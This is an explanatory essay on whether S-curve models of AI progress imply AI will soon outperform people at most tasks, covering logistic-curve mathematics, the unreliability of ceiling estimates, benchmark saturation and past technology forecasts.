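# Does the S-curve model of AI progress imply that AI will soon outperform people at most tasks?

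## The argument and its hidden premises

An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Biologists use such curves to describe population growth, economists the spread of new products, and engineers the performance of machines. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), some people place AI on the early or steep part of the curve and conclude that it will soon do most tasks better than people. Others point to the flat top and conclude that progress is about to stall.

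An epidemic is a familiar example of an S-curve. Suppose one person in a town of 100,000 catches a new virus, and infections at first double every three days. This is exponential growth, which means that the total grows by a constant percentage per period and its doubling time stays the same. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives the rule of thumb that ten doublings make a quantity about a thousand times larger, so after a month about 1,000 people, or 1 percent of the town, have had the virus. Less than three weeks later, half the town has had it. By then an infected person mostly meets people who have already been ill, so the spread slows. Growth stops speeding up and starts slowing at the inflection point, which falls at half the final total on the logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve. After another three weeks nearly everyone has had the virus, and the total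 flattens out at a level called the ceiling.

AI researchers measure progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score successive systems. Those scores often also follow an S-curve. The flat top is called benchmark saturation, which means that the best systems score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them.

### The argument from the steep part

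People rarely state the argument in full. An investment writer comes close in Fat Tail Daily's *The Problem with Exponentials* (2026), describing the S-curve as slow progress, sudden acceleration and then a plateau, and saying that AI "appears to be entering that middle phase". The heads of AI companies use more dramatic language. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". Lagerkvist had already complained in *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress* (2023) about people who went straight from "science advances exponentially" and "a chatbot is near human level on certain tasks" to the conclusion that general AI is imminent.

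For the conclusion to follow, the argument needs these steps:

1. AI progress follows an S-curve.
2. AI is now on the early or steep part of that curve.
3. The ceiling lies above human performance on most tasks.
4. The climb past human performance takes years, not decades.
5. So AI will soon outperform people at most tasks.

The S shape matters less to the argument than it seems to. If the ceiling is high enough and the climb takes only years, the conclusion follows whether the path is an S, a straight line or a staircase. The S gives an impression of speed, but calling part of the curve steep doesn't specify how long that part lasts. It can last weeks in an epidemic and decades in a regrowing forest. The writer at Fat Tail Daily puts AI at the start of the steep part but still tells readers that it will not take their jobs tomorrow, though it could command entire sectors by the mid-2030s.

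### The mirror argument

The opposite view has a slogan, "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", which Scott Alexander quotes in order to attack it in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The slogan amounts to a claim that growth must end some day. To reach a conclusion about people and their work it needs company:

1. AI capabilities have so far grown exponentially.
2. No exponential growth lasts, so AI progress will turn out to be an S-curve.
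3. Progress is now close to the inflection point, or past it.
4. The ceiling lies below human performance on most tasks.
5. So AI will level off before it outperforms people at most tasks.

Hardly anyone disputes that growth must end, even among people who take explosive AI progress seriously. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) models AI systems that speed up AI research and grants that exponential growth usually turns out to be the start of a larger S-curve. But the plateau may lie many orders of magnitude above the starting point. In his equation for logistic growth, the modeller has to supply the ceiling.

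The claim about the inflection point matters because it would limit how high the ceiling can be. On a logistic curve, a quantity past the inflection point is already more than halfway to its ceiling, so it can at most double. Without that claim, the mirror argument implies only that progress will level off at some unknown height, and AI could pass every human expert before then.

### What the shape leaves open

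*The AI Bottle* (2026), an essay on a Duke University site, shows that one picture can support both sides of the argument. It takes up a thought experiment by Albert Bartlett in which bacteria double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At 11:55 the bottle is still 97 percent empty. If AI is at 11:55, it is only a few doublings from filling its surroundings, but the essay also lists shortages of training text and energy that could stop the growth. Bartlett could say what happens at noon because he had chosen the size of the bottle and the doubling time himself, whereas nobody knows the size of AI's bottle.

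Epidemiologists are much better placed than AI forecasters to predict a turning point, because they know how an infection passes from person to person and that no epidemic can infect more people than there are. Their forecasts of turning points are still poor. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model to Spain's active Covid cases up to 29 March 2020, when the lockdown had already begun to bend the curve. The model matched the past data well, but its plausible forecasts ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The estimated chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak was only 26 percent. The peak came around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise on error-free artificial data, the forecasts still varied widely.

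The ceiling was hard to predict in other outbreaks too. In Brazil's Zika epidemic, estimates of the final number of cases settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point, according to *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*. Toronto's SARS outbreak of 2003 levelled off and then started again, and the method in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* could detect the turning points only five to ten days after they had happened. Some forecasts do succeed. The one in *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown*, finished on 10 April 2022, correctly predicted that the turning point would come three days later, on 13 April.

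A slowdown in AI could therefore be the approach to a ceiling or, as in Toronto, a lull before a second wave. Rapid progress doesn't show where the ceiling is either. Both arguments need separate support for their premises about where AI is on the curve and how high the ceiling is, and there are some reasons to draw on for the ceiling. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), considers it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. Human level is not a natural stopping place for software that its owners can copy, speed up and give more memory. The report also contains the best counterargument, which it calls the abstraction barrier. Systems that learn from human writing may be unable to form concepts that people have not already formed. In the report's example, a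 model trained only on texts from before Newton would hardly arrive at general relativity.

If the barrier is real, it would hold a single AI system at roughly human level. That would make a machine Einstein less likely, but it would matter much less for paid work, little of which requires new concepts. For the mirror argument to work, the ceiling would have to be lower than human level.

### Three quantities, one shape

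Much of the confusion comes from using "S-curve" for plots of different things. The number of people who use a technology often follows an S-curve, and its ceiling is the number of possible users. When that curve flattens, the market is full, but the product may keep improving for decades. A steep rise in users also does not show that the product outperforms people at any task, since everyone in an office can use an assistant whose work they have to correct.

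Measures of how well a technology performs, however, may have no maximum. One such measure for AI is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Measures of this kind can grow exponentially for a long time, which tempts people to extrapolate them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and projects AI about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, although the paper also describes exponential growth as "ultimately unsustainable". The projection has no ceiling and no benchmark for human performance. Without that benchmark, a multiple of GPT-4's capability doesn't show whether AI can do a surveyor's job.

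The design of a fixed test caps scores at 100 percent. Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* used this against Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who had drawn exponential curves through benchmark scores. One of the benchmarks was GDPval, in which professional judges compare AI's work with that of human experts. Mollick's curve stood at 87 percent on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100 percent in late April. That objection is correct. But the post then treats the scores as evidence that AI itself is improving along a slowing, logistic path. This doesn't follow, because scores must flatten near the top mark however fast the systems are improving in other respects.

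A few months later, in One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, Mollick reports that GDPval and two measures of how many hours of programmers' work an AI can do are all growing superexponentially, meaning that their doubling times keep getting shorter. GDPval scores are percentages, so unlike a count of hours, they cannot grow that way for years. Mollick also warns that AI remains weak in many areas, which a rising average tends to hide.

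### "Soon", "most tasks" and "outperform"

A forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong, so "soon" needs a time limit. A fair reading is within about five years, which from December 2026 means by the end of 2031. This includes the timeline Amodei gave in early 2025, in an interview quoted in Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025), when he expected AI to "gradually get better than us at almost everything" within two or three years, but it excludes the mid-2030s.

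"Most tasks" means more than half of the tasks people are paid to do. This is a lower bar than Amodei's "almost everything", but it still includes physical tasks such as lifting patients and wiring houses. Most evidence about AI covers only work done at a computer. Genewein and colleagues, for instance, define human-level AI by performance on most "cognitive" tasks and leave out forecasts about robots.

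"Outperform" is the vaguest of the three because it depends on whom AI is compared with. Genewein and colleagues compare human-level AI with the median person, and superintelligence with tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The median person is untrained in most jobs, so a system can beat that person at auditing and still be worse than any working auditor. The boldest forecasters use a demanding test for one occupation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather replace all its human researchers with AI than employ the world's best human team without AI. If they are right, AI will outperform people at AI research, but whether it will do so in the rest of the economy is a separate question.

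The answer can also depend on price. MIT Technology Review's *Experts predict when artificial intelligence will exceed human performance* describes an early survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had presented papers at two machine-learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 replied. It asked when AI would be both better and cheaper than humans at various tasks. A system that does superb work but costs three times a person's wage doesn't meet that standard. Nor does a mediocre system that costs a hundredth of the wage, though employers may still choose it over a person.

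The argument also depends on reliability. A system that gets each step right nine times in ten will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only about 35 percent of the time, if the errors are independent. Researchers cited by MIT Sloan estimate that by 2030 AI could succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time, at a quality they call minimally sufficient, with near-perfect work several years further off. On this forecast, AI would meet a lenient standard within the five-year window but probably not a strict one. The gap between tests and daily work may be even larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, at 80 percent success, and found that the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. How far these figures measure the same thing is part of a wider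 dispute about time horizons.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Curves fitted to time horizons, composite scores and models' errors in predicting text provide evidence about the shape of AI progress and AI's current position on the S-curve. If the epidemics are a guide, forecasters can identify an inflection point from such curves only after it has passed. The record of earlier technologies shows how often forecasters correctly judged a technology's position and ceiling from little more than a curve.

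The better evidence about the ceiling comes from the causes of progress: how long companies can keep adding chips, money, data and research effort, and what happens when one of these runs short. Fields such as chess, where machines have already passed people, offer a direct check on whether progress tends to stop at human level.

Checking past forecasts against what happened helps test the premise that the climb takes years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for the preceding 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. This is evidence for a fast climb, though 18 months is a short record for judging a five-year claim.

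Trials that compare AI with workers on the tasks they are paid for directly measure the remaining gap between AI and human performance, without relying on any curve. Adoption figures are the weakest evidence for either argument, because they show that people find AI worth using, and AI can be worth using long before it outperforms them.

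## What the mathematics of the curve allows one to infer

A logistic curve has only three parameters, and whether it ever passes human level depends on one of them. The standard formula is

y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here y is the quantity on the vertical axis, such as the number of infections or some measure of AI performance, t is time, and K is the ceiling. The growth rate r determines how fast y rises early on, when growth is nearly exponential and y doubles every 0.69/r years. The date t₀ is the midpoint, or inflection point, where y is half of K. The notation exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The exponential term is very large long before the midpoint, so y is close to zero, and it shrinks toward zero long after the midpoint, so y approaches K.

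The same curve follows from a rule about how fast y grows at each moment:

growth per year = r · y · (1 − y/K)

Without the bracket, the equation would describe exponential growth. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) calls the bracket the damping term. It reduces growth by 1 percent when y is at 1 percent of the ceiling, which is too little to notice in real data, and by half when y is at half the ceiling.

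### When the curve passes people

Let H be the human level, measured on the same scale as y. Putting H in place of y and solving for t gives the date on which the curve reaches it:

t = t₀ + (1/r) · ln(H / (K − H))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so the date exists only if K is greater than H. If H is less than half of K, the logarithm is negative and the curve passes people before its inflection point, while growth is still speeding up. If H is more than half of K, the curve passes people after growth has begun to slow. A real slowdown in AI would therefore be compatible with AI overtaking people later on.

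Two curves both start at 1 and at first double every six months, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 100,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 60 | 64 |
| 4 | 204 | 255 |
| 5 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 6 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 8 | 985 | 39,590 |
| 10 | 999 | 91,294 |

After three years, the low curve is at about 60 and the high curve at about 64. If each measurement can be off by 10 percent, a forecaster can't tell which curve the measurements come from, although one ceiling is a hundred times the other. The low curve reaches its inflection point at about 5.0 years and the high curve at about 8.3. If the human level is 2,000, the low curve never reaches it, while the high curve does so after 5.5 years, almost three years before its growth starts to slow.

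The crossing date hardly depends on the ceiling once the ceiling is well above human level. Raising the high curve's ceiling from 100,000 to a million brings the crossing forward by only five days. A ceiling of 2,500, which is barely high enough for a crossing, delays it to 6.6 years. The date depends mostly on the growth rate, which can be estimated well from early data. So a short record of AI progress can be used to estimate when AI would pass people if nothing stopped it first, but it contains very little information about whether something will stop it.

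### How well a fit can find the ceiling

Debecker and Modis measured the error by fitting some 35,000 logistic curves to artificial data (*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, 1994). Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range, and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Modis later restated the rule with 95 percent confidence (*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, 2007).

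An error of 20 percent would be good enough for most purposes, but a forecaster can't know that half the curve has passed without knowing the ceiling. In the example above, three years of data cover 6 percent of the low curve and less than 0.1 percent of the high one, and the forecaster can't tell from the data which curve AI is following.

Estimates of a logistic curve's ceiling become precise near the end of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to the running total of American crude oil produced by traditional methods. The data cover 85 percent of the curve, and the margin of error on the ceiling is 2.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the curve's midpoint was in June 1976, so this estimate came too late to predict when growth would slow. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds an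 extremely wide range of plausible ceilings when the data come from only the early and middle parts of a logistic curve.

This is because the brake, the bracket in the growth rule, is almost exactly 1 while y is small, whatever the ceiling K is, so the data contain almost no information about K. Sandberg and colleagues cite a calculation showing that early measurements determine the growth rate but barely constrain the ceiling, while measurements after the inflection point do the opposite.

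They also ran a small experiment. They drew five noisy points from a curve with a ceiling of 1, the last when the curve had reached 27 percent of that ceiling, and estimated the ceiling from those points. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages make the method look more reliable than it is, because individual estimates varied widely around both, and the procedure ruled out any ceiling above 2 from the start, though nobody can supply such a limit for AI.

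The errors also tend to be underestimates. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, a fitted curve will flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this bias worse. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates tend to put the ceiling near twice the current level and the inflection point near the present day. In their simulated epidemic, the predicted turning point kept moving later along with the forecast date until the real one arrived. Modis tries to compensate by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, one forecast Modis made this way, of the number of American Nobel laureates, was 18 percent too low ten years later. Modis attributed this to bad luck, since the error was within the expected margin.

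This bias is a problem for the mirror argument, which needs AI to be near or past its inflection point. A fit that places the inflection point around today is weak evidence that it is there, because the method often gives that result when the true inflection point is years away. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, though they warn that it could be an upper bound if growth is strongly held back from the beginning.

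All these error margins assume that the process is logistic, and it may not be. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve whose ceiling doesn't slow growth until y reaches half the ceiling. Curves with different ceilings are identical below that point, so even infinitely many perfect measurements there could not distinguish them. They get a similar result from a less contrived model, a contagion in which 10 percent of the population differs from the rest in immunity and incubation time. Two versions of that epidemic match for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

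Knowing that a curve has passed its inflection point is not enough to tell how much growth remains. A quantity can at most double after this point if it follows a logistic curve, which is symmetric. On the Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, the inflection point comes at 37 percent of the ceiling, so the quantity can still grow by a factor of 2.7. For epidemics, Castro and colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate the end with certainty even after the turning point.

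### Why a fixed test gives an S-curve

Test scores have a known ceiling, but it belongs to the test rather than to AI. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, shows what this does to the shape of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a version of it to AI systems:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, so σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The score is 50 percent when capability equals difficulty. The slope α depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and scores rise sharply once systems become good enough.

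Suppose capability rises by exactly one unit every year, α is 1, and capability matches the difficulty of the test in year 4.

| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Success rate | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 0.14 |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 20.1 |

The yearly gains in the success rate are 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress sped up sharply in year 3 and began to slow after year 5, although the systems improved by the same amount every year. In general, if capability grows by g units a year, the score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, a growth rate of α times g, and a midpoint on the day capability equals difficulty.

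A harder test shifts the whole curve later. If the year-7 systems take a benchmark that is three units more difficult, they score 50 percent, where the curve is steepest. The inflection point now comes three years later, although the systems haven't changed. A flat stretch near zero is as misleading as one near the top, because systems can improve a great deal before their scores begin to rise.

Scores on real tests don't always range from 0 to 100 percent. Ho and colleagues note that scores on a multiple-choice test with four options start at about 25 percent, because guessing earns that much, and that mistakes in the answer key can keep the best systems below 100. Their formula also simplifies by representing all of a system's abilities as one number. It still predicts scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Epoch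 AI, a research group, uses the same approach to compute its Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Flat, straight or explosive

The last three columns of the table describe the same seven results. Progress levels off when plotted as success rates, follows a straight line when plotted as capability, and accelerates when plotted as successes per failure, with a larger gain in the final year than in all the earlier years combined.

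The choice of vertical axis also affects the shape of the curve in actual AI data. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is their capability score. Each additional unit of capability therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so a steady rise in the score corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks. Two people can look at much the same systems and disagree about whether progress is gradual or explosive because they have chosen different axes.

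According to Lewis's *General capability* (2026), claims about speed need an axis on which every step represents the same improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Lewis thinks that AI has no such scale. Lizka's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) gives one reason. Benchmark designers choose how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty, which stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. For example, FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, has 300 problems. A jump of 20 percentage points could mean that a system has become much better at mathematics, or that it has learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems.

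Lizka has more confidence in measures with natural units, and she counts time horizons, which are measured in hours, among them. But a task that takes a person twice as long doesn't necessarily require twice the ability, so we can infer less from the natural unit than it seems.

Changing the scale can't change whether AI or people are ahead, as long as the new scale keeps the results in the same order. If human experts score 73 percent on the test in the table, AI matches them in year 5 in every column. The inflection point, however, depends on the scale. The success rate has one in year 4, but capability and successes per failure have none. Anyone who argues that AI has passed its inflection point therefore has to say which scale they mean and justify using it.

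### Stacked S-curves

Even if a ceiling is real, it may apply to only one technology. When a successor arrives, a second S-curve starts on top of the first, so the total can keep growing even though each curve levels off. *Forecasting* shows the early spread of Covid in America, from March to July 2020, as two S-curves stacked in this way.

The total's growth depends on when each new technology appears and how high its ceiling is, and a curve fitted to one technology contains no information about either for the next one. Suppose a new technology appears every five years with ten times the ceiling of the one before. The total then grows tenfold every five years, or doubles about every year and a half, even though each technology flattens out. If the ceilings are all equal, the total rises by the same amount every five years. If no more technologies appear, the total stops growing once the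 last one flattens out.

The next step can also be hard to see. Modis calculates that growth passes most smoothly from one process to another when the new one is 3 percent complete as the old one reaches about 90 percent. A plot of their combined total would then look very much like a plateau.

In these examples the contributions add up. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, multiply them instead, on the view that training a language model to reason boosts abilities it already has. Their theorem concerns k technologies, each following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1:

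f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Here x is time and α is now the gap between one technology's midpoint and the next. They prove that the total goes through three phases:

- Up to time 0, f(x) lies between one fifth of exp(kx − αk(k + 1)/2) and the whole of it. This is exponential growth at k times the rate of a single technology.
- Between time 0 and the last midpoint, at kα, f(x) is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
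- After the last midpoint, f(x) stays between 1/4 and 1.

The proof uses the fact that a technology well before its midpoint multiplies the total by a factor that grows exponentially, while one well past its midpoint multiplies it by almost exactly 1. So all k technologies contribute to growth at first, and then they stop contributing one at a time. With three technologies that each double every six months early on, the total at first doubles every two months, then every three, then every six, and then it levels off. With these six-month doublings, the requirement that α be at least 2 means that the midpoints are at least 17 months apart.

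Ge and colleagues describe progress as continuing exponentially until the last midpoint, but the doubling time lengthens throughout the middle phase. The difference could be easy to miss in a long, noisy record. Their point is that a series of separate technologies, each levelling off, can therefore look like one exponential trend.

The theorem assumes that the technologies multiply, have equal speeds and ceilings, and have evenly spaced midpoints. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplication still needs to be validated for AI. Taken literally, multiplication also keeps the product close to zero until the last technology matures, but language models were useful well before anyone trained them to reason. The version that Ge and colleagues fit to AI data avoids this problem by letting reasoning add to a base that works without it.

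The plateau comes from fixing k, the number of technologies, in advance. Each technology has a ceiling, so their total must eventually stop growing. If a new technology instead arrived every five years and each one multiplied the total by ten, the total would grow exponentially for as long as they kept arriving. Ge and colleagues accept this. In their model, progress levels off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave the odds of that to people who know the field.

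## How S-curve forecasts of earlier technologies turned out

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularized the S-curve among managers with his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort companies had put into improving it. The curve starts slowly because engineers are still solving basic problems, and it flattens because further effort brings less improvement as the technology approaches a physical limit. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the examples of sailing ships, which depend on the power of the wind, and copper wire, which can carry only so much data.

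Foster's horizontal axis shows effort, so a technology with shrinking returns can still improve steadily from year to year if companies keep raising their spending. Managers who wanted to use the theory to switch to a successor before the old technology reached its limit had to know where that limit was. The MIT notes warn that the curve is "not a magic forecasting tool".

In 1992 Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School examined how useful S-curve theory was in the disk drive industry. Individual components followed S-curves, but some companies got far more performance than others out of the same kind of component before its curve flattened. Companies that switched early to a successor component gained no advantage. Christensen suggested that forecasting a plateau can cause one, because companies stop trying to improve a technology they believe has reached its limit.

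In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested whether performance followed an S-curve in 14 technologies from four markets. They found that it did not follow a single S-curve. It typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, so a forecaster could easily have mistaken a flat period for the technology's limit.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, compared forecasting methods on 25 technologies, including lamps, batteries, printers and computer memory. They held back the last five years of data for each technology, fitted the formulas to the rest, and measured how far the forecasts were from the actual values.

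| Forecasting method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Irregular steps with waits between them | factor of 1.22 |
| No change at all | factor of 1.27 |
| Logistic curve | factor of 1.31 |
| Gompertz curve | factor of 1.36 |
| Exponential growth | factor of 1.57 |

The S-curve forecasts were more accurate than exponential ones but less accurate than assuming no change. Assuming no change did well partly because Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year, and in many years no better one appeared. They estimate that improvements came almost 20 years apart on average in incandescent lamps, but only 15 months apart in magnetic storage. The most accurate method, which forecasts progress in steps, was also their own. When they gave every method extra information, such as a technology's age and the number of its competitors, the logistic and exponential forecasts were about equally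 accurate, and both were still worse than the step forecasts.

Older technologies can also recover after a rival has passed them. In Sood and colleagues' data, liquid crystal displays overtook cathode ray tubes in screen resolution in 1996. The tubes then regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001.

### How well steady trends predict costs

Forecasts without any ceiling have a better record when the quantity is cost. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, among them beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels. The records covered 10 to 39 years. For each past year they fitted six rules to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The two most important rules were:

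- Moore's law in a general form: cost falls by a constant percentage every year.
- Wright's law: cost falls by a constant percentage every time the total number of units ever produced doubles.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did nearly as well. A more complicated rule that combined the two fit past data well but predicted so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

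Moore's law and Wright's law performed alike because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If total production grows as exp(gt) while cost falls as exp(−mt), then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. Suppose cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every three years. Cost then falls by about 7 percent a year, and both rules fit this equally well. If the doubling time later lengthens to six years, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by less than 4 percent a year, while Moore's law still predicts about 7 percent.

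AI forecasters face the same ambiguity. AI spending and capabilities have grown together, so plotting capabilities against time doesn't show whether progress would continue if spending slowed.

The results of Nagy and colleagues support extending a steady trend rather than assuming that it is about to bend, but only for a limited time. Using solar costs up to 2009, they projected that a home system would produce electricity for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the top of the range is about 27 times the bottom. They found that technologies differed from one another about ten times as much as the six forecasting rules did. None of these rules includes a ceiling, so the study did not test S-curves against exponential trends.

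The sample probably makes progress look steadier than it is, because Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of unbroken data, and a technology that failed early is unlikely to have that much. They also studied costs, but whether AI will outperform people is a question about performance. Sood and colleagues studied the best performance available, and exponential forecasts of it did badly.

### Aircraft, solar panels and chips

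Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes one technology that levelled off and another that did not, though forecasters kept predicting it would. The first is aircraft. Their speed record rose through three or four generations of engines, each improving until it reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, set by an American SR-71 spy plane in 1976.

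Alexander thinks that an engineer could have worked out the limit of the last type of engine, and that an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one. Faster flight was physically possible, since an American rocket plane, the X-15, flew about twice as fast as the official record in 1967. It doesn't count toward the record because a bomber carried it into the air. The official record is about 80 times the top speed of a human sprinter, so progress in this field levelled off long after machines had passed people.

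The second case is solar power. The International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook repeatedly showed new installations levelling off near their rate at the time, but they kept growing. The agency calls its projections scenarios, which depend on assumptions about government policy, but people often read them as forecasts. Installations measure adoption, not performance, but the mistake resembles the tendency of early logistic fits to place the inflection point near the present.

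Alexander also cites United Nations projections of birth rates, which repeatedly showed a decline ending too soon. His other example is the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI time horizons, which he says the next model soon exceeded. These cases show that experts can predict a plateau too early many times in a row. But Alexander selected them as notable failures, so they don't show how often such predictions fail.

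Moore's law originally described growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. People have predicted the end of this growth many times. According to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), in 1995 Moore himself expected five more generations of chips, and he later expected three more, with an end around 2015.

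Chipmakers kept the number growing with new techniques, including finer ways of printing circuits, new materials, and transistors that stand up from the surface of the chip. The forecast itself may have helped. Sood and colleagues cite Moore's own suggestion that semiconductor companies invested heavily to reach the performance his law predicted before their competitors did. This is the reverse of the effect Christensen described in disk drives. But other measures of the same chips did level off. Processor clock speed, for example, had risen for decades but almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s.

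### Kurzweil, Modis and the next curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees Moore's law as one part of a longer sequence. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, written around 2001, he listed five technologies that carried computing through the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each followed its own S-curve. As one technology approached its limits, the pressure to replace it grew, and the successive replacements produced continuing exponential growth.

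Kurzweil expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limits within 10 to 15 years and three-dimensional computing to take over. He was partly right. Manufacturers now stack memory cells in hundreds of layers, but most processors still have a single layer of transistors.

Kurzweil accepts that a sequence of S-curves can stop. He says transport has levelled off at the top of an S-curve because better communication has met many of the needs that once required travel. On this view, a successor technology appears only if people still want more of what the old one provided. For AI, demand for better systems would then matter as much as new ideas.

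Modis replies that the sequence itself follows a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases the overall total also levelled off. Both totals had obvious limits, though, because there are only so many stable elements and only so many places in Italy that need a railway. The corresponding limit for computing or AI is much less clear.

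Modis bases his estimate of how much growth remains on the moment when an exponential trend begins to have a serious impact on society. He argues that the trend must already have reached about a tenth of its ceiling by then. In his examples, which include American oil production and world population, at most a 14-fold increase remained. Computers don't fit this rule. The IBM PC of 1981, whose processor had 29,000 transistors, was soon changing office work. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip from 2021, has 57 billion, about two million times as many.

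Modis also predicted that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would grow less than eightfold from its level around 2012 and reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. His latest data point was Intel's Poulson processor, which had 3.1 billion transistors, so the predicted maximum was about 25 billion. Within nine years, Apple's M1 Max had more than twice that many. The comparison is imperfect because the M1 Max also contains a graphics processor, but its transistor count is not far below the 70 billion that doubling every two years would have produced.

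Modis's other method uses the time between successive products. In his model of stacked curves, product lifetimes are longest in the middle of the large curve and get shorter as it approaches its ceiling. Microsoft had replaced Windows Vista after little more than half the time it took to replace Windows XP, and Modis expected Windows 7 to have a similarly short life. He concluded that the technology was between 69 and 80 percent exhausted. But Windows 10, released in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had. The frequent release of new AI models is therefore poor evidence that AI is close to a ceiling.

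Kurzweil's account has fitted computing better than Modis's so far, but for aircraft, no new S-curve followed the last one. Neither account provides a way to predict whether a technology will develop like computing or like aircraft.

### Lindy's law as a fallback

Alexander recommends studying what causes a trend, as an epidemiologist studies how a virus spreads. For people who don't trust anyone's account of the causes, he proposes Lindy's law as a default, which gives a trend of unknown cause a median remaining life equal to its present age. He compares this to finding a geyser with a sign that gives the time since its last eruption. Another eruption within the hour is likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, and extremely unlikely if it was 100,000 years ago.

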